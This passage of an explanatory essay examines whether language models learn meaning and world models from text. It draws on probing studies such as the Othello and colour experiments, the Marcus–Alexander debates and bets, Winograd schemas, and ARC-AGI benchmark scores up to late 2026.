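Charpentier and colleagues describe a study in which models trained on 100 million words also fell well short of children at noticing when a speaker breaks Grice's principles of conversation. These models could not reliably learn a task from examples in the prompt either. Other researchers have found that the internal mechanism for learning from such examples develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

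*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announces that the 2026 competition includes more languages. However, children learning any language can learn from more than words.

### Senses, action and other people

A word count leaves out what a child sees and touches while hearing the words, and LeCun has argued that a child's eyes take in far more data than a model's training text contains. Blind children learn language without sight, but Mueller and colleagues cite research linking sight to faster learning. Children also learn words for visible things sooner than abstract words, as one would expect if seeing the things helps.

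Adding pictures has done little for the small models so far. In the 2024 round, entrants could use unlimited images alongside 100 million words, and none beat the organisers' baselines. This is weak evidence against grounding, because the technique may be at fault. Charpentier and colleagues report that one team beat the baselines in 2025 by changing how a model combined images with text, and that the competition's rules may have held such models back. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for objects that a child can pick up, drop and ask for.

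Children talk with people who respond to them. To imitate this, the 2025 round of the BabyLM Challenge let a larger model correct or grade a small model's writing. Some of these entries improved on their baseline, but models that only read text generally scored higher. The larger model could comment on a story's grammar and coherence, but a parent can also hand a child the toy they have named.

Children may also start with evolved biases about grammar, objects and other people, as nativists believe. Comparing the number of words that children and models receive leaves out anything inherited. If children inherit part of what they need, a model that starts from random parameters has to get that part from its data, and needing more text would not by itself show that it has a worse way of learning.

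In *Large language models have learned to use language*, the psychologist Gary Lupyan (2025) argues that learning from text has succeeded, whatever the differences between models and human learners. He points out that a general-purpose network with a simple rule for reducing prediction errors has learned to use language well enough to pass for a person in conversation. For Lupyan, use is what counts, so he rejects a study that took ChatGPT's failure to draw a sentence's grammatical structure as evidence that it lacks the principles of language. His five-year-old cannot do that either, yet speaks perfectly well.

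The linguist Evelina Leivada, who worked with Dentella on the comprehension study, holds the opposite view. In an article about that study earlier the same year, she wrote that intelligence, reasoning and the connection of words to the world cannot emerge as a by-product of statistical inference (Leivada, 2025). The study compares a language model to a painter who copies a face from photographs but does not get to know the person that way.

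The comparison with a painter who has only seen photographs works better for reference than for inference. The painter has never met the sitter, just as a model trained only on text has never met Franck. But models now answer questions about who read to whom, while a copyist could not answer new questions about the sitter. Leivada's "cannot" is a claim about what is possible in principle. The mistakes of seven models could not have established it, and the later successes make it harder to defend for reasoning.

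Lupyan acknowledges that base models converse poorly and seem to become able to judge grammar explicitly only after further training on examples of instructions and answers. The chatbots that persuade people learned from text and then from people's responses to it. Their success therefore shows that a network can learn to use language from data, but not that web text alone was enough.

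## Evidence from inside the models

A correct answer doesn't show how a model produced it. Two models could both give the correct answer that seven frogs are now on a log, one because it kept a count through the story and the other because similar stories in its training text ended in "seven". Researchers who have a model's parameters can record every number the network computes while producing an answer and look for the count among them. Most studies of this kind therefore use open models or small networks built for the purpose, and few cover the strongest chatbots.

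The studies mainly test whether a model's representations of colours, places or the squares of a game board are related to one another as the things themselves are. This bears directly on inference but only partly on reference, because a model could place Lyon correctly between Paris and Marseille without having any link between the name and the city.

### Probes and their controls

A transformer represents each token as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which adds to the vector. The numbers at any stage are the model's activations. To find out whether they contain information about some property, such as a word's part of speech, a researcher records the activations for many words, labels the words and trains a probe to predict the labels from the activations. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a fixed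 weight and adds up the results. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences.

A high score has two possible explanations. The activations may contain the property in an accessible form, or the probe may have learned the task itself and used the activations only to recognise each word. To separate these, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 parts of speech. "Dog" might have label 17 in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang then defined

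selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives results for three probes of ELMo, an early language model trained on 5.5 billion words.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

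All three probes identify parts of speech equally well. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units did nearly as well on meaningless labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence about what ELMo encodes.

Control tasks assume that the activations cannot contain the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on such labels and so looked unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite. Each random label depends only on its word, so a probe can easily learn the labels from activations that clearly identify words. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that a property is missing from the activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, it means that researchers cannot tell which explanation is right.

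The control also has to test for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predicted whether copying an internal state from a chain of reasoning would produce the right answer. Copying early states worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat it.

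### Changing an activation

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. Suppose that a model has two activations, 3 and 4, that the second one is the number of frogs, and that the later layers compute the answer as

1 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 3

A probe can easily find the 4, but the model's answer doesn't depend on it. If a researcher changes the 4 to a 7, the answer is still 3.

To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change the activations so that a probe gives a different result, run the remaining layers, and check whether the output changes as the new value implies. Careless changes can also disturb the output, so the experiment is convincing only if researchers predict the specific new output in advance.

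### An inferred Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of discs that the players may have placed many turns earlier.

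Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in Othello from a list of previous moves, given only as square names such as C5 and D6. The network started from random parameters and had no built-in information about the board or which squares were adjacent. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02% on games it had never seen.

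They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than their minimum of 26.7% on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the trained network's best layer, but at least 25.4% of the time on the untrained network. This probe could not work out the board by itself, so the trained network must have computed most of the board state.

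For the intervention, Li and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished games and picked one square in each. They adjusted the network's activations, layer by layer, until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state. Then they compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each missing or illegal move as an error. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit, because they fitted the old board, and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that no legal game could produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned the right moves for those boards from any game in its training data, so it must have applied something like the rules of Othello to the board it had inferred.

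### "Mine" and "yours"

The failure of the linear probes suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simple form by training a linear probe to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white. This probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for a linear probe for black and white.

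With the labels "mine" and "yours", the rule is the same for both players: a legal move traps a line of "yours" between a new disc and one of "mine". A network that relabels the discs every turn therefore needs only one version of the rule. To recover the colours, a linear probe would have to treat "mine" as black on one turn and white on the next, which is impossible with a fixed set of weights. A probe that recognised every empty square (53% of squares) but guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 53% + 47%/2 ≈ 76% of the time, close to the accuracy of the linear probe for black and white.

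The simpler description also made the intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed the activations x with a single addition,

x′ = x + α × p

where p is the probe's vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" and α sets the size of the change. When they flipped a disc this way, the average number of errors was 0.10, against 2.72 with no change. When they erased a disc, it was 0.02, against 2.73.

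A researcher who had used only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that the network did not represent the board. A probe can fail because the researcher looked for the wrong property, much as a prompt can fail because the tester chose the wrong wording.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the network doesn't always rely on the complete board. They compared the earliest layer where a probe could recover all 64 squares with the earliest layer where the predicted moves were all correct. From about the middle of a game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in a game, most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough. Yet editing the network's internal board in the second half of a game still changed the predictions as expected, with an average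 of 0.112 errors against 1.988 without the edit. The network therefore seems to combine a shortcut with the full calculation. This fits the finding by Vafa and colleagues that Othello models often reconstruct a wrong board that has the right legal moves.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision, and the features were very similar across models.

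The Othello network is a useful test of the octopus argument because it received only form. It learned what a sequence of moves implies about the board, although it had no way of learning that people play the game with discs. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, since a few exact rules determine which moves are legal and the network trained on 20 million games. When Li and colleagues trained it on about 112,000 championship games instead, its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time and the best probe was wrong about 9.4% of the time. Web text is far less regular than either set of games.

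### Colours learned from text

Researchers looking for similar structure in models trained on ordinary text need a subject whose structure they already know. Colour is a good choice because scientists have mapped how people perceive it. The CIELAB system gives every colour three coordinates, for lightness, position between red and green, and position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look.

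Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared this map with the representations of 18 common colour words in BERT and two similar text-only models. They used the names that 51 people had given to 330 colour samples. They placed every colour word in the same set of simple sentences, so that differences in context could not explain differences between the words' representations.

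One method ranked pairs of colour words by similarity, first in the model and then in CIELAB, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A score of 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. In the controlled sentences, the best layer of BERT scored 0.24, a weak but statistically significant correlation that disappeared when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours. The other method used a linear probe to predict a sample's coordinates from the words people used for it. Its selectivity was 0.76 for BERT, where 1 would mean that the probe explained all the variation and the control explained none.

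Much of this structure was available without a neural network. When Abdou and colleagues used simple statistics about which words occur next to each colour word, the probe's selectivity was 0.72. These results suggest that correlations between words contain a good deal of information about how colours look, even if GPT-3 learns only such correlations, as Marcus and Davis had written.

The match was worse for colour words that often occur in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" and "Black Death". Merrill and colleagues had suggested that assertions could provide a kind of indirect grounding, but the match was no better for words that often occur in statements like "the banana is yellow". Abdou and colleagues also point out that people blind from birth show a striking understanding of which colours are similar, so people too can evidently learn some of this structure from text and conversation.

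### Directions on a grid

A language model could know how colours or directions relate to one another without knowing which colour or direction each word refers to. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model could learn what the words refer to from a few examples in its prompt. They did not examine activations, so their evidence about internal structure is indirect.

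In one experiment, the prompt represented a small world as a text grid of zeros with a single 1. If the 1 was in the top right corner, the correct word was "northeast". The prompt contained examples of some directions, such as north and east, and the model then had to name others, such as south and west. For colours, the prompt paired numerical codes with names, mainly for shades of red, and the model then had to name shades of blue.

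The web contains many colour-code tables and descriptions of grids, so a model might have remembered the answers. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the worlds. In one rotated grid, every example called the east "north", so the right word for the south was "east". Someone lost in the woods who is wrongly told that east is north will likewise conclude that west is south. In a further control, they assigned the words to positions at random, which destroyed the relations between the words. The table shows how often GPT-3 gave the right word.

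| Task | Original world | Rotated worlds | Random world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from the examples, in new grids | 43% | 46% | 18% |
| Directions missing from the examples | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours missing from the examples | 23% | 21% | 11% |

GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated worlds as in the original, so memory does not explain its scores. It did much worse in the random world, which suggests that it used the relations between the words. Its performance was still poor, given that guessing among the eight directions would be right 13% of the time. The marking was also lenient, accepting "red" for "deep tuscan red". GPT-2 models did no better than guessing on the missing directions.

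The rotated worlds also suggest that text can teach a model much of a structure, which it then needs only a little experience to ground in the world. North, east, south and west have the same relations to one another after a quarter turn, so no amount of text about those relations alone could show a learner which way is north, but a few examples can.

Colours and directions are easy cases, however. *The Vector Grounding Problem* describes them as parts of the world with an intrinsic relational structure. "Left", for example, gets its meaning from its relation to "right". The word "coconut" doesn't get its meaning from its relations to other words in the same way.

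### Places and dates

In the largest of these studies, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 base models the names of tens of thousands of places and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. A linear probe then predicted each place's latitude and longitude from those activations. They did the same with the years in which historical figures died, works of art and entertainment came out, and The New York Times published its headlines.

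The measure of accuracy was R², where 1 is perfect. For the 70-billion-parameter model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and only 0.36 for places in New York City, many of which are obscure. For dates, it ranged from 0.75 for headlines to 0.89 for songs, films and books. More powerful probes did hardly any better, and larger models had more accurate representations.

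A probe could get a high score even if the model had no map. Suppose the activations for "Lyon" indicate only that it is in France. A probe trained on the coordinates of many French places could learn to put everything French near the centre of France, and the map would then be in the probe. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data and then had the probe locate places there. They scored each prediction by the share of other places that the probe put closer to the true location, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right position.

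Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned its own coordinates, which the probe converts into latitude and longitude. They cannot rule out that the model stores a hierarchy of regions that crosses national borders. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses their data to look in Llama 2 for curved arrangements of places and dates, which a single straight direction would not fully describe.

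Gurnee and Tegmark also changed the activations of individual neurons. One neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model responded strongly to dates. When they set it to different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book appeared. Setting another neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting certain words about places. For example, the probability it gave to "Europe" after "one of the tallest active volcanoes in" fell to about a seventh of what it had been.

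These results show that the model uses some of what the probes found. They are less complete than the Othello results because nobody moved a city on the inferred map and checked whether the model's answers about its neighbours, climate and distance from other cities changed to match. One of the "space neurons" mattered most in sentences about climate. The model may use a place's location to predict its climate, or the neuron may track climate itself, which varies with latitude.

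### Smell, touch and movement

People often write about how colours, places and dates relate to one another, but other aspects of meaning depend more on the body. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on about 4,442 words. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rated the words on 18 scales, using instructions matched to those given to thousands of people in earlier studies. Seven scales, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture, did not directly concern the senses or movement. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned actions with parts of the body.

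People also disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues compared the agreement between a model and a person with the agreement between two people. In 16 of 28 comparisons on scales that did not concern the body, they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less well than people agreed with each other. The same was true of 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. GPT-4 did best, matching people on all seven scales that did not concern the body, four of the six for the senses and two of the five for movement.

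These are ratings, not activations, so a model might represent more about a flower's smell than its answers show. But the pattern fits the idea that text leaves out some of what people learn through their bodies. It fits less well with the idea that a model without grounding must fail equally on all aspects of meaning.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether training on images narrows the gap. The models with visual training, GPT-4 and Gemini, agreed better with people on scales related to vision, and also on touch and on how easily a word brings an image to mind. However, GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on images, so images may not have caused the improvement. In earlier preliminary tests, Abdou and colleagues found no major difference between text-only models and models trained on text and images. These tests covered only relations between colours, which text already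 describes fairly well.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared models' representations of words with categories from classic psychology experiments. The models formed broad categories, such as birds and furniture, much as people do. They were much worse at capturing finer distinctions, such as people's view that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Knowing that penguins are birds is enough for many inferences, but someone who says "I saw a bird in the garden" expects the listener to picture something more like a robin than a penguin.

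### Convergence with image models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that models trained on text and models trained on images might come to represent the world in the same way, because text and images both reflect the same world. Huh and colleagues tested this on pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the other pictures that an image model represented as most similar, and for each caption, the other captions that a language model represented as most similar. They then scored the two models by how much these lists overlapped. Better language models tended to score higher, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the paper leaves open whether that amounts to strong agreement.

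If such a test compares ten neighbours for each of 1,000 pictures, random lists would overlap by only about 1%. A score of 0.16 would therefore be far above chance, even though more than eight of every ten neighbours would differ. The score also depends on the size of the collection. Among 1,000 varied pictures, the nearest neighbours of a dog may include any animal, so two models can agree if they share broad categories. Among a million pictures, the nearest neighbours might be other dogs of the same breed, and the models would have to share the finer distinctions that Shani and colleagues found to be weak.

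Yuan and Søgaard provide a more controlled test, in which seven models learned similar features of an Othello board. But all seven learned from lists of moves, so the result shows that models with different designs can converge on one structure, not that models trained on text and models trained on images do.

If the representations did converge almost completely, a researcher could learn a translation from one to the other using a few labelled examples. *The Vector Grounding Problem* reports that such mappings between language and image models can be precise. If the shared structure were irregular enough to match in only one way, the researcher might not need examples. A map of the continents can be matched to a copy of itself in only one orientation, whereas the four compass points look the same after a quarter turn. Given a large collection of unlabelled photographs, the octopus might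 then work out which ones showed coconuts, but with telegraph messages alone it would have nothing to match the words to.

### The two diagnoses

The Othello experiments refute the strongest form of the claim that prediction cannot teach structure. Without being designed to, Li and colleagues' network built the kind of updated record that Marcus thought a reliable system needs, and its moves depended on that record. Its labels "mine" and "yours" work somewhat like the variables that Marcus thought neural networks lacked, because one rule applies to whichever player is about to move.

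The evidence is weaker for ordinary language. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas, who fine-tuned two language models on short texts about changing situations and found that the models' activations contained at least weak information about the current state. A weak record would fit the mistakes about frogs and dry cleaning better than no record. So Marcus's diagnosis may still describe many failures if it means that models trained on web text keep unreliable records, not that they can't keep any.

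The evidence gives more support to the claim that the models lack grounding, provided the claim is limited to particular parts of meaning. The models learned much of the structure of colours and places from text, but less of what people learn by smelling, touching and moving. The experiments also don't show whether the models' representations are linked to the things themselves, since a map inside Llama 2 could fit the Earth without anything in the model connecting it to the Earth. Theories of reference differ on whether such a link needs more than the right structure and history.

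### Representations that a model does not use

A model can contain a representation of the relevant information and still give a wrong answer. One reason is that next-token prediction strengthens the connection between a representation and an output only where that connection helps to predict the training text. A model may therefore use a volcano's location to complete a sentence about Europe, because the web contains many such sentences, but not to answer an unusual question about which of two volcanoes is farther from Hamburg. The reversal curse has a similar cause.

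The model may also use a shortcut to reach an answer. In late Othello games, the network often computed the legal moves before it had computed the complete board. A shortcut like this works as long as it gives the same answer as the full calculation, but it causes errors when a tester writes a case in which the two differ. That would explain how some models could solve a word problem and then fail on the same problem when an irrelevant clause was added.

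Sometimes the representation is present but too weak, or develops too late in the network for the remaining layers to make full use of it. Writing out intermediate steps can help, because each new token gives the network another pass through all its layers. Researchers can also test for weakness by strengthening the representation and checking whether the answer improves. Beckmann and colleagues did this with the taxi model, which then handled detours better.

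## What became of the reported failures

If a new model correctly answers a question that an old one got wrong, that suggests the mistake was a limit of the old model and not of language models in general, unless the new model learned the answer from the published example. Most of the critics' published questions test meaning in the sense of what a description implies, such as where a person's clothes are.

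### Marcus's prompts on later models

In June 2022 Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. Five answers were clearly right: there were three trophies, there were four cookies, the person from Mykonos spoke fluent Greek, the person from Hamburg spoke fluent German, and drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle would probably be fatal. Two were wrong. In one, keys left in the pub were in a purse, and in the other, a broken bottle still held a third of a litre after all the water had run out. Alexander was unsure about the other two, so he counted between five and seven correct answers. He also wrote and tried a similar prompt for each one, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples to the training data.

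One of the doubtful answers was to the prompt "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", which GPT-3, like GPT-2, completed with "Spanish". For both models, this may be a sensible guess about how people finish the sentence rather than a mistake about the town. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 700 of 1,000 people from Trenton speak only English and the other 300 also speak Spanish. If one in 100 of the first group would write that they speak fluent English, and ten in 100 of the second would mention their Spanish, the sentence ends with "English" 7 times and with "Spanish" 30 times. "Spanish" is then the better continuation, even though all 1,000 people speak English. GPT-3 went on to describe the speaker as a proud Latina, which fits this reading. When Alexander began with "If someone grew up in Trenton, their first language is most likely", GPT-3 continued with "English".

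The wording of the prompt about the keys also misled GPT-3, because "My keys are now" suggests that somebody has moved them. When asked directly where the keys were, GPT-3 answered that they were on the table in the bar. Misleading wording does not explain its failure with the water bottle.

Alexander then tried six prompts that the 2020 version of GPT-3 had failed. The newer version got four right and scored 4.5 out of 6. For example, it placed the clothes at the dry cleaner's, and it took the legs off a dining table that was too wide for a doorway. Alexander gave half a mark for a lawyer who wears a bathing suit to court, because GPT-3 recognised that this was unusual, and no mark for a story about buying a present for Jack, in which GPT-3 wrote, "He has a top. He will like a bottom."

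Davis and Marcus answered by rerunning 80 of their 2020 prompts, including the ones GPT-3 had passed the first time. The success rate was 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. The standard error of that difference is about 7 percentage points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Some answers got worse. GPT-3 correctly counted seven frogs on a log in 2020 but counted five in 2022.

They pointed out that Alexander had tested only old failures, so his test could detect improvement but not decline. An unchanged model would also seem to improve on such a test. If its answers varied enough to give it a 45% chance of passing any prompt, it would pass 2.7 of six old failures on average at a second attempt, and four or more about a quarter of the time. The effect is probably smaller in practice because real prompts differ in difficulty, but it is a good reason not to conclude much from a score of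 4.5 out of 6.

Davis and Marcus marked strictly, failing an answer that told a diner without a soup spoon to ask the waiter for a spoon or a fork. They also conceded that GPT-3 was much less prone to absurd answers than its predecessor. Some of the remaining mistakes were serious. GPT-3 dated a photograph to 1928 or later, although the prompt said that it showed Andy Warhol, born that year, with Gustav Klimt, who had died in 1918.

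*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, reports that GPT-4 answered all 15 of Alexander's prompts correctly. By then the prompts had been on the web for years. One commenter suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on them, but another reworded a couple and GPT-4 did just as well. A third noted that the published articles mostly contain GPT-3's wrong answers, so a model that merely absorbed them would have learned the mistakes. That is a fair point, but the articles also explain some of the right answers. For example, Marcus and Davis wrote that the sensible way to get a wide table through a door is to turn it on its side.

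### The general kind of failure

Marcus replied to Alexander within a day. He accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to answer a given prompt correctly, but he saw "zero qualitative change". In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, he argued that what matters is whether the same general kinds of failure recur. He listed errors in biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, failures to keep track of objects and people, and non sequiturs. OpenAI kept its training data secret and might have added the published examples to it. Marcus described a new failure in a postscript. Someone had discovered that GPT-3 did better on some problems when the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", and Davis used this phrase when he asked GPT-3 how long it would take for a cow that died yesterday to be alive again. GPT-3 answered that the burial would take a few hours and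 the birth of a new cow nine months.

Marcus also offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of reasoning within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined in a second reply on Astral Codex Ten, because he expected them to succeed. They disagreed about whether such failures show that a model lacks some special ability to model the world. Alexander thought that people model the world only roughly, through layers of pattern-matching that sometimes add up to logic. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. One child is a tiny sample, but the comparison is reasonable, since nobody concludes from a small child's mistakes that the child cannot understand language.

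Both sides used tests that suited their own case. Alexander reran a fixed list of published prompts, and a model can pass those without being any better at new ones. Marcus proposed to search until he found failures, and such a search can succeed even when a model has improved greatly. If he and Davis tried 300 difficult prompts in a day, they would find 150 failures in a model that failed half of them and still find six in a model that failed 2%. As with the GPT-3 prompts of 2020, only a count of every attempt would show whether failures had become rarer.

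### The image bet

Alexander had already made a different bet in 2022, with a commenter called Vitor, about programs that draw pictures from descriptions. These programs clearly showed the problem of compositionality, because they could include everything in a description but ignore how the words fitted together. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 put the lipstick on the astronaut.

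Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, the best image model of the time would draw ten pictures for each of five descriptions, such as a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the five descriptions, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

| Date | Model | Descriptions passed | Who decided |
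|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Evaluators at the data-labelling company Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with the agreed judge |

In September 2022 Alexander had judged Imagen's pictures himself, given them three out of five and announced that he had won, so outsiders' opinions mattered. By June 2025 the result was not in doubt, because GPT-4o drew all five correctly at the first attempt. It still made mistakes on a longer description of a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key. Alexander compared this to a person who hears a long instruction once and can't keep all of it in mind.

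In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but said the result meant little. He wrote that a developer can train a model on any set of published prompts without giving it a general solution. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, among them a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed all four times. Within an hour he had found half a dozen clear failures. He predicted that such cases will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, a year from now, because he considers the limitation inherent in language models.

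The bet set a much looser standard than Marcus's test. Under its terms, a model that got one picture in five right would have an 89% chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten. Marcus judged pictures one at a time, and his description included more characters and numbers of limbs that rarely occur in photographs. GPT-4o failed on it four times in a row. A model that was right half the time would do that only once in 16 tries, so GPT-4o's success rate was probably well below half. The evidence fits models that learned to combine a few attributes reliably between 2022 and 2025 but became less reliable as the list got longer or stranger.

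### Winograd schemas

Fixed prompts quickly become outdated as tests, so some researchers have tried to design tests that a model can't pass by remembering text. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed one based on an example by Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU. In Winograd's example, city councillors deny some demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence", and "they" refers to the councillors. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators.

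A tester picks one sentence of each pair at random, so any strategy that ignores the changed word, such as choosing the nearest noun, is right half the time. The rules also ban sentences with easy clues. They exclude a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because they were pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant, and a pair about a racing car that is "fast" or "slow", since "fast" often occurs near "racing car".

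Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2022) recount the history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. At a contest in 2016, no system did much better than chance. In May 2019 one of the co-authors reached 72.5%, and by November another group had reached 90.1%. The best systems were large language models with extra training on similar pronoun problems. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that solving the schemas is no substitute for common sense, and they admit that others had warned them. In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques without advancing understanding.

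Some of the success probably came from memorisation. The original schemas have been on the web since about 2010, and one large collection of training text contains 58.2% of them, according to a study cited in *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025). A later test, WinoGrande, has about 44,000 similar problems and keeps the answers to its final test set private. People score 94% on it. Gevers and colleagues reworded the sentences of its validation set so that the missing word comes last, and all ten open models they tested did worse, by 6 to 12 percentage points. The largest Llama 2 model fell from 78% to 70%. They found that memorisation had very little effect on the WinoGrande scores, so sensitivity to wording looks like the better explanation for the drop. But the rewording also changed the scoring. For the original sentences, they compared the probabilities the model gave to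 the words after each candidate. With the candidate last, no words follow it, so they compared the probabilities of the candidates themselves, and a model may favour a name simply because it is more common.

WinoGrande is little help in judging the newest models, because developers seem to have stopped reporting scores on it. GPT-4's 87.5%, from 2023, is still the top score on LLM Stats' *Winogrande* page. In 2015 Davis wrote 60 schemas, still unpublished in 2022, that would make a cleaner test than anything on the web.

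### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests contain no language, so they measure generalisation and not knowledge of meaning. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, from 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player must find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it in few moves. People can solve all of the games.

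ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, publishes the scores. These are from July to November 2026, and all are percentages.

| Model | Month | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
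| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |

Earlier in the year, ARC-AGI-3 had looked like a clear dividing line. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how they failed in 160 recorded attempts. In one common pattern, a model worked out what a single action did but built a false theory of the game around it. Marcus had made a similar complaint about GPT-2, that it could name the right type of answer without a correct picture of the situation.

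The leap to nearly 100% is partly due to a change in the test conditions. A model plays through a harness, a program that shows it the game and determines what it keeps from one turn to the next. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which passes on only the notes the model chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, and 96.7% with that harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to the widely repeated comparison between 99.9% and GPT-5.6's 7.8%, because the lower score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is with 62.7%, which is still an eightfold rise in two months. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar gain from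 changing memory settings but not the model.

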